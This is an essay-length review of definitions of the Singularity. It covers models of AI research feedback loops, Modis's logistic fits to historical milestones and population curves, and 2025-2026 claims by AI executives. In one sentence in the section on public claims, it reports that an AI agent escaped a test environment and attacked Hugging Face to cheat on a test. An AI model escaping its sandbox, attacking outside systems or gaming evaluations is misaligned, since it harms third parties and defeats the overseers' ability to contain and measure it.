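Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI must contribute to AI research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. Research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling research inputs roughly doubles software efficiency. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Progress therefore keeps accelerating by itself if each 4.5-point gain doubles effective research, an increase of roughly 15%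 per point.

They then compared this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If researchers' productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, it doubled about every 8 points, or rose about 9% per point. At that rate the loop was too weak to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was probably too high. They also expect each point to have a larger effect as models become more capable, so an average over 2025 and early 2026 may already be out of date.

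Their estimate leaves out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since December 2025, experimental efficiency has doubled every 4.6 points, almost exactly the required rate. Adding this to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, they calculate that a fully automated laboratory could sustain the acceleration under most plausible assumptions about how much each extra point improves an AI researcher. But if a third of the research budget still pays for people, the acceleration sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

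The same trend substantially changes one forecast of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has a model in which better taste alone can make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. With co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, this happened in 51% of simulations, and the median date for superintelligence was mid-2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their measurement, it happened in 88%, and the median date moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend measured over less than a year on eight small tasks will continue, and that the ability to choose problems, which they did not measure, will improve just as fast.

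AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips and better data. In 2026 Tom Davidson and three co-authors worked out when several such loops together produce explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues explain a simple version of the test, which adds up the strengths of the software loop, the loop in which AI income pays for training, and the loop in which it pays for research computing. Progress accelerates if the total is more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would not be enough alone, but it would be if the other two loops added 0.5. This acceleration would be slower than one that needed only software, because companies would first have to use the money to build data centres.

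### Factories and robots

Davidson and colleagues rely on historical trends for the two hardware loops. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys, a far higher return than any estimate for software. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as thought, so AI designers without new equipment would get a lower return. Chips will also get closer to physical limits. Davidson and colleagues still give a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain accelerating progress without the other loops.

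The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, doubling the number of robots doubles how many of both they can build. Any improvement that robots make to their own design pushes the return above 1. Scarce materials push it down, though new techniques have more than made up for scarcity in the past. This loop has the best chance of sustaining itself, at 80%, but the slowest start. A chip factory takes years to build, partly because it needs printing machines that only a few companies can make, and those companies depend on other specialised machines. Politics can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

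Nobody has measured how fast a fully automated industry could copy itself, because none exists. Davidson and colleagues use fruit flies to show what physics allows. Two flies can become about two hundred in eight days, doubling their number and the total computing power of their brains roughly every day. If effective compute doubled every day, it would grow about 100 times as fast as it has in recent years. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, and flies grow on food that someone else supplies, so we can infer little from the comparison about how soon engineers could build such an industry.

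Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip design are too weak to drive an explosion, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as factories multiply. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and before the surge ends, the resulting technology shortens the delays in building chips and factories. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls until industry catches up.

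In the bumpy scenario, people who define the Singularity by cheap computing power could say that it had happened during the surge, while those who require molecular factories would still be waiting for it. Governments would have more warning of the second stage than of the first, because a company can train a model in secret but cannot easily hide mines, power lines and chip factories.

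## Historical curves and the inflection-point definition

All three explosions that Davidson and colleagues describe end at physical limits, so progress must be fastest at some point along the way. Under the inflection-point definition, that point is the Singularity. People who have tried to date it have mostly studied the history of great inventions, world population, and economic output since the Stone Age.

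### Where the definition came from

The definition comes from the FAQ that Krieger and colleagues wrote for the Extropians. A surviving copy, which its host partly adapted, does not contain the words "inflection point". In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky quotes an old version as "the time when technological development will be at its fastest". Sandberg used nearly the same words in *The Singularity*, on his 1990s website, the Transhuman Page.

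The name "inflection point" seems to be Sandberg's. The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in 1998 that Sandberg had distinguished three versions of the Singularity. In the Transcension, people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable. The Wall is another name for the prediction horizon. At the Inflexion Point, the S-curve of progress starts to flatten. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version, because people who believed in it tended to stop asking questions and to feel helpless.

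The Extropians' list also gives a date of about 2035 for the "near edge" of the Singularity, but this is an estimate of when growth takes off, not of when it reaches the inflection point. The estimate is based on a raw brain capacity of 10^17 bits per second, about 50,000 times that of the hundred or so personal computers that one engineer's salary could buy in 1998. If computers double in power for the money every two years, they close that gap in about 32 years, and the world's total brainpower then starts to jump. The inflection point is where growth stops accelerating, which could come much later if the ceiling is far above the human level.

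### The mathematics of the peak

In symbols, Sandberg's logistic equation is

X′ = r(K − X)X

where X is the level of knowledge or technology, X′ is how fast it rises, K is the ceiling and r sets the pace. Rearranging the right-hand side shows where growth is fastest:

r(K − X)X = r[K²/4 − (X − K/2)²]

The squared term is never negative, so growth is fastest when that term is zero, at X = K/2. The speed there is rK²/4.

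Growth stays within 10% of its maximum while X climbs from about 34% to 66% of the ceiling, which takes 1.9 times as long as one doubling at the start of the curve. If technology doubled every ten years in its early phase, this period of near-maximum growth would last about nineteen years.

On a logistic curve, half of the absolute growth remains after the inflection point. But people usually count progress in computing by doublings, and a quantity at half its ceiling can double only once more. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the climb takes about twenty doublings, and nineteen of them come before the inflection point. The twelve orders of magnitude of room that Davidson and colleagues give software amount to about forty doublings, so on a logistic curve the inflection point would come about one doubling before the end of the explosion.

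Whether growth has a peak can depend on whether it is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Sandberg calculates that a civilisation spreading at the speed of light, one of the limits on the Extropians' list, reaches a volume of space that grows with the cube of time. That volume grows by 331 units (33%) between years 10 and 11, and by 30,301 units (3%) between years 100 and 101. Percentage growth keeps falling, but the absolute gain is larger every year, so it never peaks. An inflection point requires a stricter limit, such as a ceiling on the total volume.

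Sandberg considers it less obvious that knowledge, culture or "pure value" has an inflection point. Physics limits how much information an object can store, but the limit for an object of one kilogram and one metre is about 10^43 bits, which is far too high to matter soon.

### Why early data cannot date the peak

Early data reveal little about a logistic curve's ceiling because the curve at first resembles an exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by the fraction p/(1 − p). This formula reproduces the figures that Theodore Modis tabulated in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Modis, a physicist and forecaster, is the main advocate of an inflection point in our time.

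| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap between exponential and logistic | Time until the peak, in early doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 13% | 15% | 2.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose a technology has doubled every two years and engineers can measure it to within 5%. If they see no departure from an exponential, the ceiling could be twenty times the present level, a thousand times, or a million times. The inflection point would then be about eight, twenty or forty years away. In practice the departure takes even longer to appear, because forecasters fit the exponential to the data. Modis found that an exponential described cumulative US oil production well until 1951, when the total had already reached about 20% of the ceiling on his S-curve.

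World population is another example of the same problem. Modis fitted a logistic curve to twentieth-century data and got a ceiling of nine to ten billion people. When he fitted one to data since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, which population would approach around the year 2700. He called a forecast that distant closer to fiction than to science. Both curves fit their data, but their ceilings differ by a factor of nearly two hundred.

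Modis nevertheless thought he could put bounds on how much growth remained. Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee of the curve", the point where exponential growth starts to look explosive. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis argued that a process at this point must be between 10% and roughly 13% of its ceiling. Much above 13%, people would notice the slowdown, and below 10%, the process would be at too early a stage to have a serious effect on society. Any trend now near its knee would therefore grow only another seven- to tenfold.

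The upper bound is reasonable, but the lower one assumes that a process matters only when it is close to its ceiling. Modis's own long population curve contradicts this, because it puts today's population at about half a percent of the ceiling, and people have already transformed the planet. AI gives another reason to doubt the lower bound. Modis wrote in 2011 that he could think of no growth process that warranted concern, but the compute used to train leading models has since grown many thousandfold.

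### A population singularity that became an inflection

World population is also the best test of forecasts about historical curves, because one of those forecasts named a day. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted the equation dN/dt = aN^(1+k) to 24 published estimates for the years 0 to 1958, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The best value of k was about 1, which makes the curve a hyperbola. Von Foerster joked that people would be squeezed to death, but according to Time he did not expect an infinite population.

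On this curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it had to double between 1960 and about 1994, again by 2010 and again by 2018. It kept up with the first doubling, and Willms notes that it was ahead of schedule in 1994. Then it fell far behind, and a little over eight billion people were alive on the predicted day. *End of the world in 2026?*, a comparison with newer data, puts the break at around 2000, while Sandberg mentions a break in the 1970s. The two dates are compatible because the growth rate stopped climbing first, but population was ahead of the curve, which took a couple of decades to overtake it.

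The economist Michael Kremer showed in 1993 why a hyperbola might have fitted for so long. In Sandberg's summary, L is population, A is technology, and the model has three parts:

- Output is Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1, so extra workers add less and less.
- Population grows until output per person falls to subsistence level, so any extra output turns into extra people.
- Technology grows according to A′ = BLA, because more people have more ideas and build on existing ones.

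Since output per person never changes, population and technology have to rise together, and the percentage growth of L is (1 − α)/α times the percentage growth of A. The percentage growth of A is BL. Putting these together gives

L′ = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

Twice as many people therefore add four times as many people per year, and population reaches infinity at a finite date.

The second assumption failed. Extra output stopped leading to extra people, which Modis attributes mainly to richer people finding things they would rather do than have children. Shortages of food or land did not stop the growth. This matters for the definition because a curve can bend for reasons that nobody could have predicted from its earlier shape.

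Sergei Kapitza, a Russian physicist, built an inflection point into his equation for population growth. His curve is nearly a hyperbola for most of history, but it grows fastest around 2000 and then levels off at about twice the population of that time. Measurements agree fairly well on the timing. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, puts the largest yearly increase in 1997.

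Newer work also casts doubt on a single curve. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 2,080 years. Growth then gradually became super-exponential and accelerated again around 1700.

In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen calculated that the hyperbola reaches infinity in about 2035 rather than 2026. A curve ending around 2100 also fits newer data reasonably well. Heylighen concluded that arguing over the exact year was pointless, since the year depends on which variable and which range of data a forecaster picks. He still regarded the slowdown as revolutionary, because it broke a trend as old as humanity.

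Population was therefore predicted to reach a singularity but reached an inflection point instead, so people who expect the same of technology have a real precedent. But that precedent depends on births, and Heylighen thought that hyperbolic progress could continue if parents had fewer children and invested more in each. AI systems that do research would also add to the supply of researchers without any births.

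### Modis's milestones

Technical development, unlike population, has no natural unit, so a forecaster has to decide how to measure it before finding out when it is fastest. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, proposed measuring it by the spacing of great turning points. He defined a turning point's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the turning points on a list are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the time until the next. A turning point followed by another after 50 years therefore brings ten times as much change as one followed by another after 500.

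Modis's first list of milestones came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then collected thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist. The thirteen lists contained 302 dates, which clustered into 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. Modis plotted the change against each milestone's number instead of its date, because recent milestones are too close together on any calendar.

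Both an exponential and a logistic curve fit the milestones. On the exponential, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so the waits shrink from 13.4 years to 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. These waits add up to about twenty-five years, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by the middle of the 2020s. On the logistic, change was fastest around 1990, and the next milestones fall in about 2038, 2083 and 2152, after lengthening waits of 38, 45 and 69 years. Depending on the curve, the same milestones lead to a Singularity of infinite progress or a Singularity at an inflection point, as David LePoire noted in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth*.

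Modis preferred the logistic, partly because the exponential led to an absurdity and partly because the logistic fitted better. Its confidence level was 70%, against 30% for the exponential. These figures measure how often random errors alone would produce a misfit at least as large, not the probability that each curve is true. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when the figure falls below about 5%, so both curves passed. Modis also guessed the size of the errors for the most recent milestones, since only one list dated them.

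Kurzweil used Modis's data in a central graph in *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. He read the line as steady acceleration. The last eight milestones, with the dates Modis gave in 2012, show why the two men could disagree.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next, in years | Wait as a share of the time left until 2000 |
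|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Printing, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | | |

The waits shrink quickly until the last one, which is 45 years instead of the roughly 25 the pattern suggests. Nearly all the evidence for a slowdown comes from that one wait. Acceleration had paused earlier in the same list, when a wait of 901 years followed one of 997, and then resumed. If Modis had also counted the first microprocessor (1971), he would have split the 45 years into 21 and 24, and the acceleration would have lasted two decades longer.

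### Who chooses the milestones

The last column of the table raises a more serious doubt. From rock art, about 35,800 years before 2000, to the transistor, every wait on Modis's list was between 41% and 63% of the time then remaining until 2000. Real acceleration towards a singularity in 2000 would produce this pattern, but so would fading memory. Suppose people remember one great event from the last ten years, one from the ten to twenty years before, one from the twenty to forty years before that, and so on. Their list will accelerate towards the day they write it, whatever the year.

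Modis raised this possibility himself. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. The same worry appears in the Extropians' list, which reports that the function that best fits the dates of important events becomes infinite in the near future, but adds that observational selection could be the cause.

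Modis combined thirteen lists to remove personal bias, but this helps least where the two curves diverge. He found that only Sagan's list, of the twelve besides his own, covered the twentieth century, and Sagan's calendar is too coarse for events that close together. Modis therefore supplied the recent milestones himself. He also assigned the dates to the biochemist's list and admitted that his own guesses drew on the other lists. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class.

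When a reviewer pointed him to thirteen "critical transitions" chosen by Richard Coren, Modis fitted a logistic to those as well. It peaked around 1860, which he called exceptionally good agreement with 1990. The agreement is good on the timescale of the universe, but a 130-year gap is too wide to show whether progress is about to slow.

He also concluded from his curve that the universe is halfway through its life and has about 15 billion years left. The milestones after the first few all concern life on Earth, and most of the last ones concern human inventions, so we can't infer from them how long stars will burn.

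### Forecasts against events

The passage of time has been a better test of the curves than statistics could be. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* with twenty more years of data, Modis pointed out that the exponential curve had predicted great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had occurred. He still expected the next one around 2033. These failed predictions are the best evidence for his view, although he also decided what counted as a milestone.

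In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted AI as the latest of fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire. His 2026 paper dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic had forecast and fifteen years later than the exponential had. By his own measure, this also suggests renewed acceleration, since AI came 28 years after the previous milestone, and the two intervals before that were 46 years each. He fitted a new logistic, which puts AI at the top of the curve and the next milestone in about 2050.

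In 2002 Modis placed the peak around 1990, and by 2026 it had moved to the present. The lists differ, so the two dates are not strictly comparable, but fading memory would produce a peak that advances as fast as the calendar. The new fit has an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but nine of the thirteen points are less than a tenth as high as the largest, so this figure depends mostly on the other four. The curve also has three adjustable constants, and Modis did not compare it with an exponential this time.

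He gives two reasons to expect a bell-shaped curve regardless of the fit. One is an analogy with cream stirred into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before the cream mixes and after it has mixed completely, and complicated only in between, when it is full of swirls. He concedes that the mathematics behind this does not hold in every case, and nobody has shown that the analogy applies to societies.

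His other reason is that the yearly increase in world population peaked about 23 to 25 years before his curve of change did, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start inventing things. This resembles the semi-endogenous growth model, in which steady progress needs ever more researchers, and it would be a good reason to expect a slowdown in a world where only people do research. If AI takes over research, the speed of progress no longer depends on the number of births. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 is hard to reconcile with the idea that change in general has already peaked, at least in AI.

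### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one approach is exhausted another replaces it, so the whole sequence keeps growing exponentially. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he said that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002, even though engineers had changed technologies several times.

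Modis replied that such sequences have a ceiling of their own and that growth pauses between one S-curve and the next. He also proposed locating the middle of a sequence by how long its products last, since they last longest there and are replaced faster near either end. Windows XP had lasted longest of Microsoft's operating systems, so he concluded that Windows was more than two-thirds exhausted. Windows 10 then lasted about six years, longer than XP, which by his rule moves the middle forward by more than a decade. His forecast for the Internet was less accurate. He expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population and stay there for some time, but it kept growing, and more than two-thirds of the world's people are now online.

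These misses show that a local peak is poor evidence of a final one, but they do not prove Kurzweil right, since some sequence of S-curves could always turn out to be the last. The same applies to single sciences. LePoire (2005) applied the method to one in *Application of logistic analysis to the history of physics*. A curve for physics might well peak in the 1920s, when physicists worked out quantum mechanics, but the transistor, the laser and nuclear power all came later and were built on that work.

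In 2000 Hanson described economic history as a series of jumps, fitting three exponential modes to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each mode ended because a faster one overtook it rather than because it reached a ceiling. The growth rate rose by factors of about 250 and 140, so a similar jump from industry would bring a doubling time of nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought this only weakly suggestive, and three modes give just two jumps to generalise from. His history is still a reason not to treat a steady or slowing economy as a sign that the fastest growth is over, since someone measuring growth in the year 1000 could have found no trace of the industrial mode.

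Good fits are also easy to find. Modis once suggested to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, that anything that grows will fit a logistic (Modis, 2007). Marchetti agreed: "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took this as a provocation and insisted, rightly, that establishing a law of growth takes more than a fit. The missing element is usually a mechanism that sets the ceiling.

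### Is it more than a definition?

Yudkowsky complained that the inflection point is a definition without an argument. He asked what makes it an interesting moment in history apart from the label, and what follows from it. This is a fair objection to the Extropians' wording, because almost everyone who believes in physical limits can accept that progress will be fastest at some time without committing to when that will be or what will cause it.

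The best reply is to add Modis's claim that a ceiling exists and is fairly near. The definition then implies something about when progress will slow down. The other two forms, general AI with molecular factories and a surplus of cheap computing power, do not. If the ceiling is near, forecasters should stop extending recent acceleration, the pace of change will soon ease, and the remaining gains are modest. These are risky predictions that events can refute. However, the interesting part of the definition is now the claim about the ceiling, which needs its own evidence, and the milestones are weak evidence for it.

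Without a nearby ceiling, the inflection point can come after the other forms, as it does in the last of Ord's phases. General AI could set off an explosion, molecular factories could extend it, and the inflection point would come when both had nearly run their course.

Defining the Singularity as the inflection point would give people no warning of it. Growth looks almost the same just before and just after that point, and it can surge again after an apparent peak, so people can identify the fastest moment only some time afterward. Whether the definition is reassuring depends on when the peak occurs. Modis believed in 2002 that growth had peaked around 1990, which would leave little reason to prepare for an explosion. But if the peak is expected to follow an explosion, there is every reason to prepare before the explosion begins.

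## Public claims that the Singularity has begun, tested against each definition

Between June 2025 and November 2026, leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the payments company Stripe said that the Singularity had started or was just ahead. They used the word in different senses, and most did not explain which they meant.

### What the speakers claimed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant that researchers were using AI tools to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. He also described two slower feedback loops, in which income from AI pays for more data centres and robots eventually build other robots. He argued that if people made the first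 million humanoid robots, those robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more.

This claim is true if AI has begun speeding up its own development, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that it had by October 2026. But Altman's two images conflict, because an event horizon is a boundary and the "one smooth curve" he also describes has none. Fortune (2025) resolved this conflict by interpreting the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

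In July 2026 Altman dropped the qualifications and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models had just escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. According to *AI singularity explained* (Shivam), the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own statement, because Altman had said a month earlier that AI could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

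Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI and Tesla, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, according to LaPresse (2026). In Davos the same month, he predicted AI "smarter than any human" by the end of the year, or 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). Both statements can be true only if the Singularity begins before any machine is smarter than every person, so Musk was not using Vinge's definition. In February, he saw the beginning of the Singularity in a website where AI agents post messages to one another, as reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026). By 22 November he had gone further. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he declared superintelligence to have arrived beyond doubt, two days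 after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". Under that definition, the claim that the Singularity has begun cannot be false. Hassabis made a bolder claim in a conversation at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying that general AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Change would then be a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, which economists could check.

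Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most careful account. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is the lecture he delivered to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. He defined the Singularity as the time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He noted that for half a century countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has become less productive, and argued that AI can reverse this. His evidence included AI contributions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

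Clark quoted a sentence in which Vinge says progress will speed up when "greater-than-human intelligence" drives it, but Clark claimed only that AI was better than the vast majority of software engineers, which is a lower standard. In Bostrom's 1998 terms, Clark's claim requires Verticality but not Superintelligence. Clark also expected the general speed-up to come "in the coming years", so his examples are early signs of faster science and not yet measurements of it.

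Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Using it commits him to less than saying the Singularity has begun, because an exponential has no threshold to cross.

In an August letter to investors, obtained by Primack and Lawler (2026) for *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, Stripe's founders wrote that the Singularity began on 1 January 2026, by which they meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports the figures behind the claim. The number of companies founded through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the typical new customer earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

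In business, "inflection point" means the moment when a trend starts to rise faster, not the point of fastest growth on an S-curve. If Stripe is right that growth has just picked up, the point of fastest growth is probably still to come. Stripe's figures also cover only its own customers. Kahn cites an analysis by the Nasdaq Economic Institute in which the number of one-person firms rose 20% from 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI has evidently made it easier to start a business alone, which is a much smaller change than any version of the Singularity.

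### What the sceptics demanded

Most people who rejected these claims had definitions of their own. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real Singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was still trying to complete a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down, so Jackson had good reason to deny that AI has become independent. But Good's feedback loop does not require independence, because a machine could design a better one on a company's orders.

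Two professors at the University of Sydney (2026) objected that a model never changes its own parameters as it works and that people start every round of training. The fixed parameters matter little, since a designer can stay the same while its successor improves. The human role matters if people are making decisions that AI cannot make, such as which research goals to pursue, and Axios reports that they still are. It matters much less if they only approve a training run that then takes months.

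The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, went through several definitions and found that none had been met. People can still switch the systems off, they have not merged with computers, and employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. He also judged that AI had passed at most two of ten tests he had set for general AI. He wrote soon after Altman's podcast, before the mathematical results of October and November, so his count needs redoing, though his point about employers does not depend on those results.

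Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk's November post that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is weak evidence against superintelligence as most writers define it, because driving requires little intellectual work. It is better evidence that AI is not ready to build robots that run factories, which both Altman's robot loop and a full-stack explosion require.

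Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing today's AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day at work, because it does not keep learning on the job. He added that someone who falls into a black hole notices nothing special at the event horizon, so people might cross into the Singularity without knowing it. This is a problem for anyone who feels sure that the crossing has happened. An astronaut who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where its horizon lay, but nobody has such a formula for AI.

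### The end of 2026 under three definitions

Whether the Singularity has begun depends heavily on the definition, as three facts from November 2026 show. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. On 25 November, the US government's revised estimate put third-quarter economic growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

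If the Singularity begins when general AI gains molecular factories, the proof is weak evidence that it is near. The proof shows great ability in mathematics, the kind of thinking that depends least on experiments, because Lean can check whether an argument is correct without a laboratory. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, argued after the proof that intelligence is no longer what limits AI. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his list of the remaining limits as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Those are also the main things missing from Drexler's factory.

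The growth figure is fairly strong evidence that nobody has been running such factories for long. Factories that copied themselves every week would produce very unusual national statistics within a year, if their owner could find enough power and feedstock. A factory that made its first copy in August would not have noticeably affected the third-quarter figure. The figure also doesn't help predict how soon someone will build one, since 4.3% growth is what we would expect in the years before such factories exist.

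If the Singularity means cheap computing power, the proof is much stronger evidence that it has begun. It shows that software can do some of the hardest intellectual work, and other results suggest that laboratories can do such work in bulk. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers that addressed more than 370 open problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a 16-year-old who solved problems in combinatorics by directing AI from her laptop, though the reasoning may well have run in a data centre. The proof does not show how much computing power a general mind would need, which is what matters most under this definition. The AI was also neither fully general nor working alone, since VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

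Under the same definition, the productivity figure is moderate evidence that large numbers of general minds are not yet at work. Cheap minds could change office work without new factories. If AI had doubled the hourly output of people who produce a tenth of everything, that alone would have raised output per hour by 10%, but the actual rise was 2.1%. However, companies need time to reorganise, as More argued in 1998, so a breakthrough in the autumn could not have shown up in these numbers. Part of the 4.3% is the boom in AI investment. For anyone worried about a hardware overhang, that part is evidence that the overhang is growing.

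Neither fact helps much in locating the inflection point. A spectacular result shows that progress is fast, but not whether it will ever be faster. Counting solved famous problems would be misleading, because the stock of old ones is limited. If AI solves most of them by 2028, the number solved each year will peak and fall even if mathematics is still speeding up. Whether growth has peaked also depends on the measure. The US economy grew by 7.2% in 1984, so its fastest percentage growth is long past. But the economy is now about three times as large, so growth of 4.3% adds more output than 7.2% did then.

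Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* sets a stricter test. It measures the Singularity by the growth of the world economy and ignores local advances that barely affect the total. It predicts that growth will rise from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100% over roughly a decade, starting in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. At 4.3% the US economy would take more than sixteen years to double, and at 100% it would take one. By this measure, the proof doesn't count until it changes world output. The essay also cites Hanson's estimate that, if the next jump resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Governments that waited for economic statistics might therefore have about three years to respond.

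### What each definition predicts

Evidence can refute the forecast that usually comes with a definition, but not the definition itself. The table assumes that people who use the inflection-point definition also accept Modis's claim that the ceiling is fairly near, because without that claim they predict almost nothing.

| | General AI with molecular factories | General AI that needs little computing power | Inflection point |
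|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whichever of the two inventions comes second | Software for a general mind that existing chips can run in huge numbers | No single event; progress reaches its highest speed |
| Time from trigger to large physical change | Weeks or months with ample power and feedstock, longer without | Years, unless the new minds find ways to build factories faster; work on computers changes at once | None, because the change is already under way and begins to ease |
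| Main bottleneck | Laboratory experiments before the trigger, energy and heat after it | Chips and memory per mind, and chips for experiments | Whatever sets the ceiling |
| Warning signs | Solid structures, motors and then assemblers built by placing molecules | Falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability, and a growing stock of chips | Slower growth, which could also be a pause |
| Could one group pull ahead? | Yes, if its factories make all their own parts and energy | Yes, if minds need many chips; if they need few, only until others obtain a copy | The definition has no bearing on this |
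| What would refute the forecast | A superintelligence works on the factories for decades and fails | General AI arrives and the world's chips can run only a handful of copies | Progress goes well beyond its supposed peak speed |

The warning signs matter most in the middle column because they are already visible. Running costs are falling and the stock of chips is growing, but both would look the same now whether the decisive software was one year away or thirty. In the column for molecular factories, the signs have a natural order, and experimenters have reached only the earliest stage.

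### Preparing for the right one

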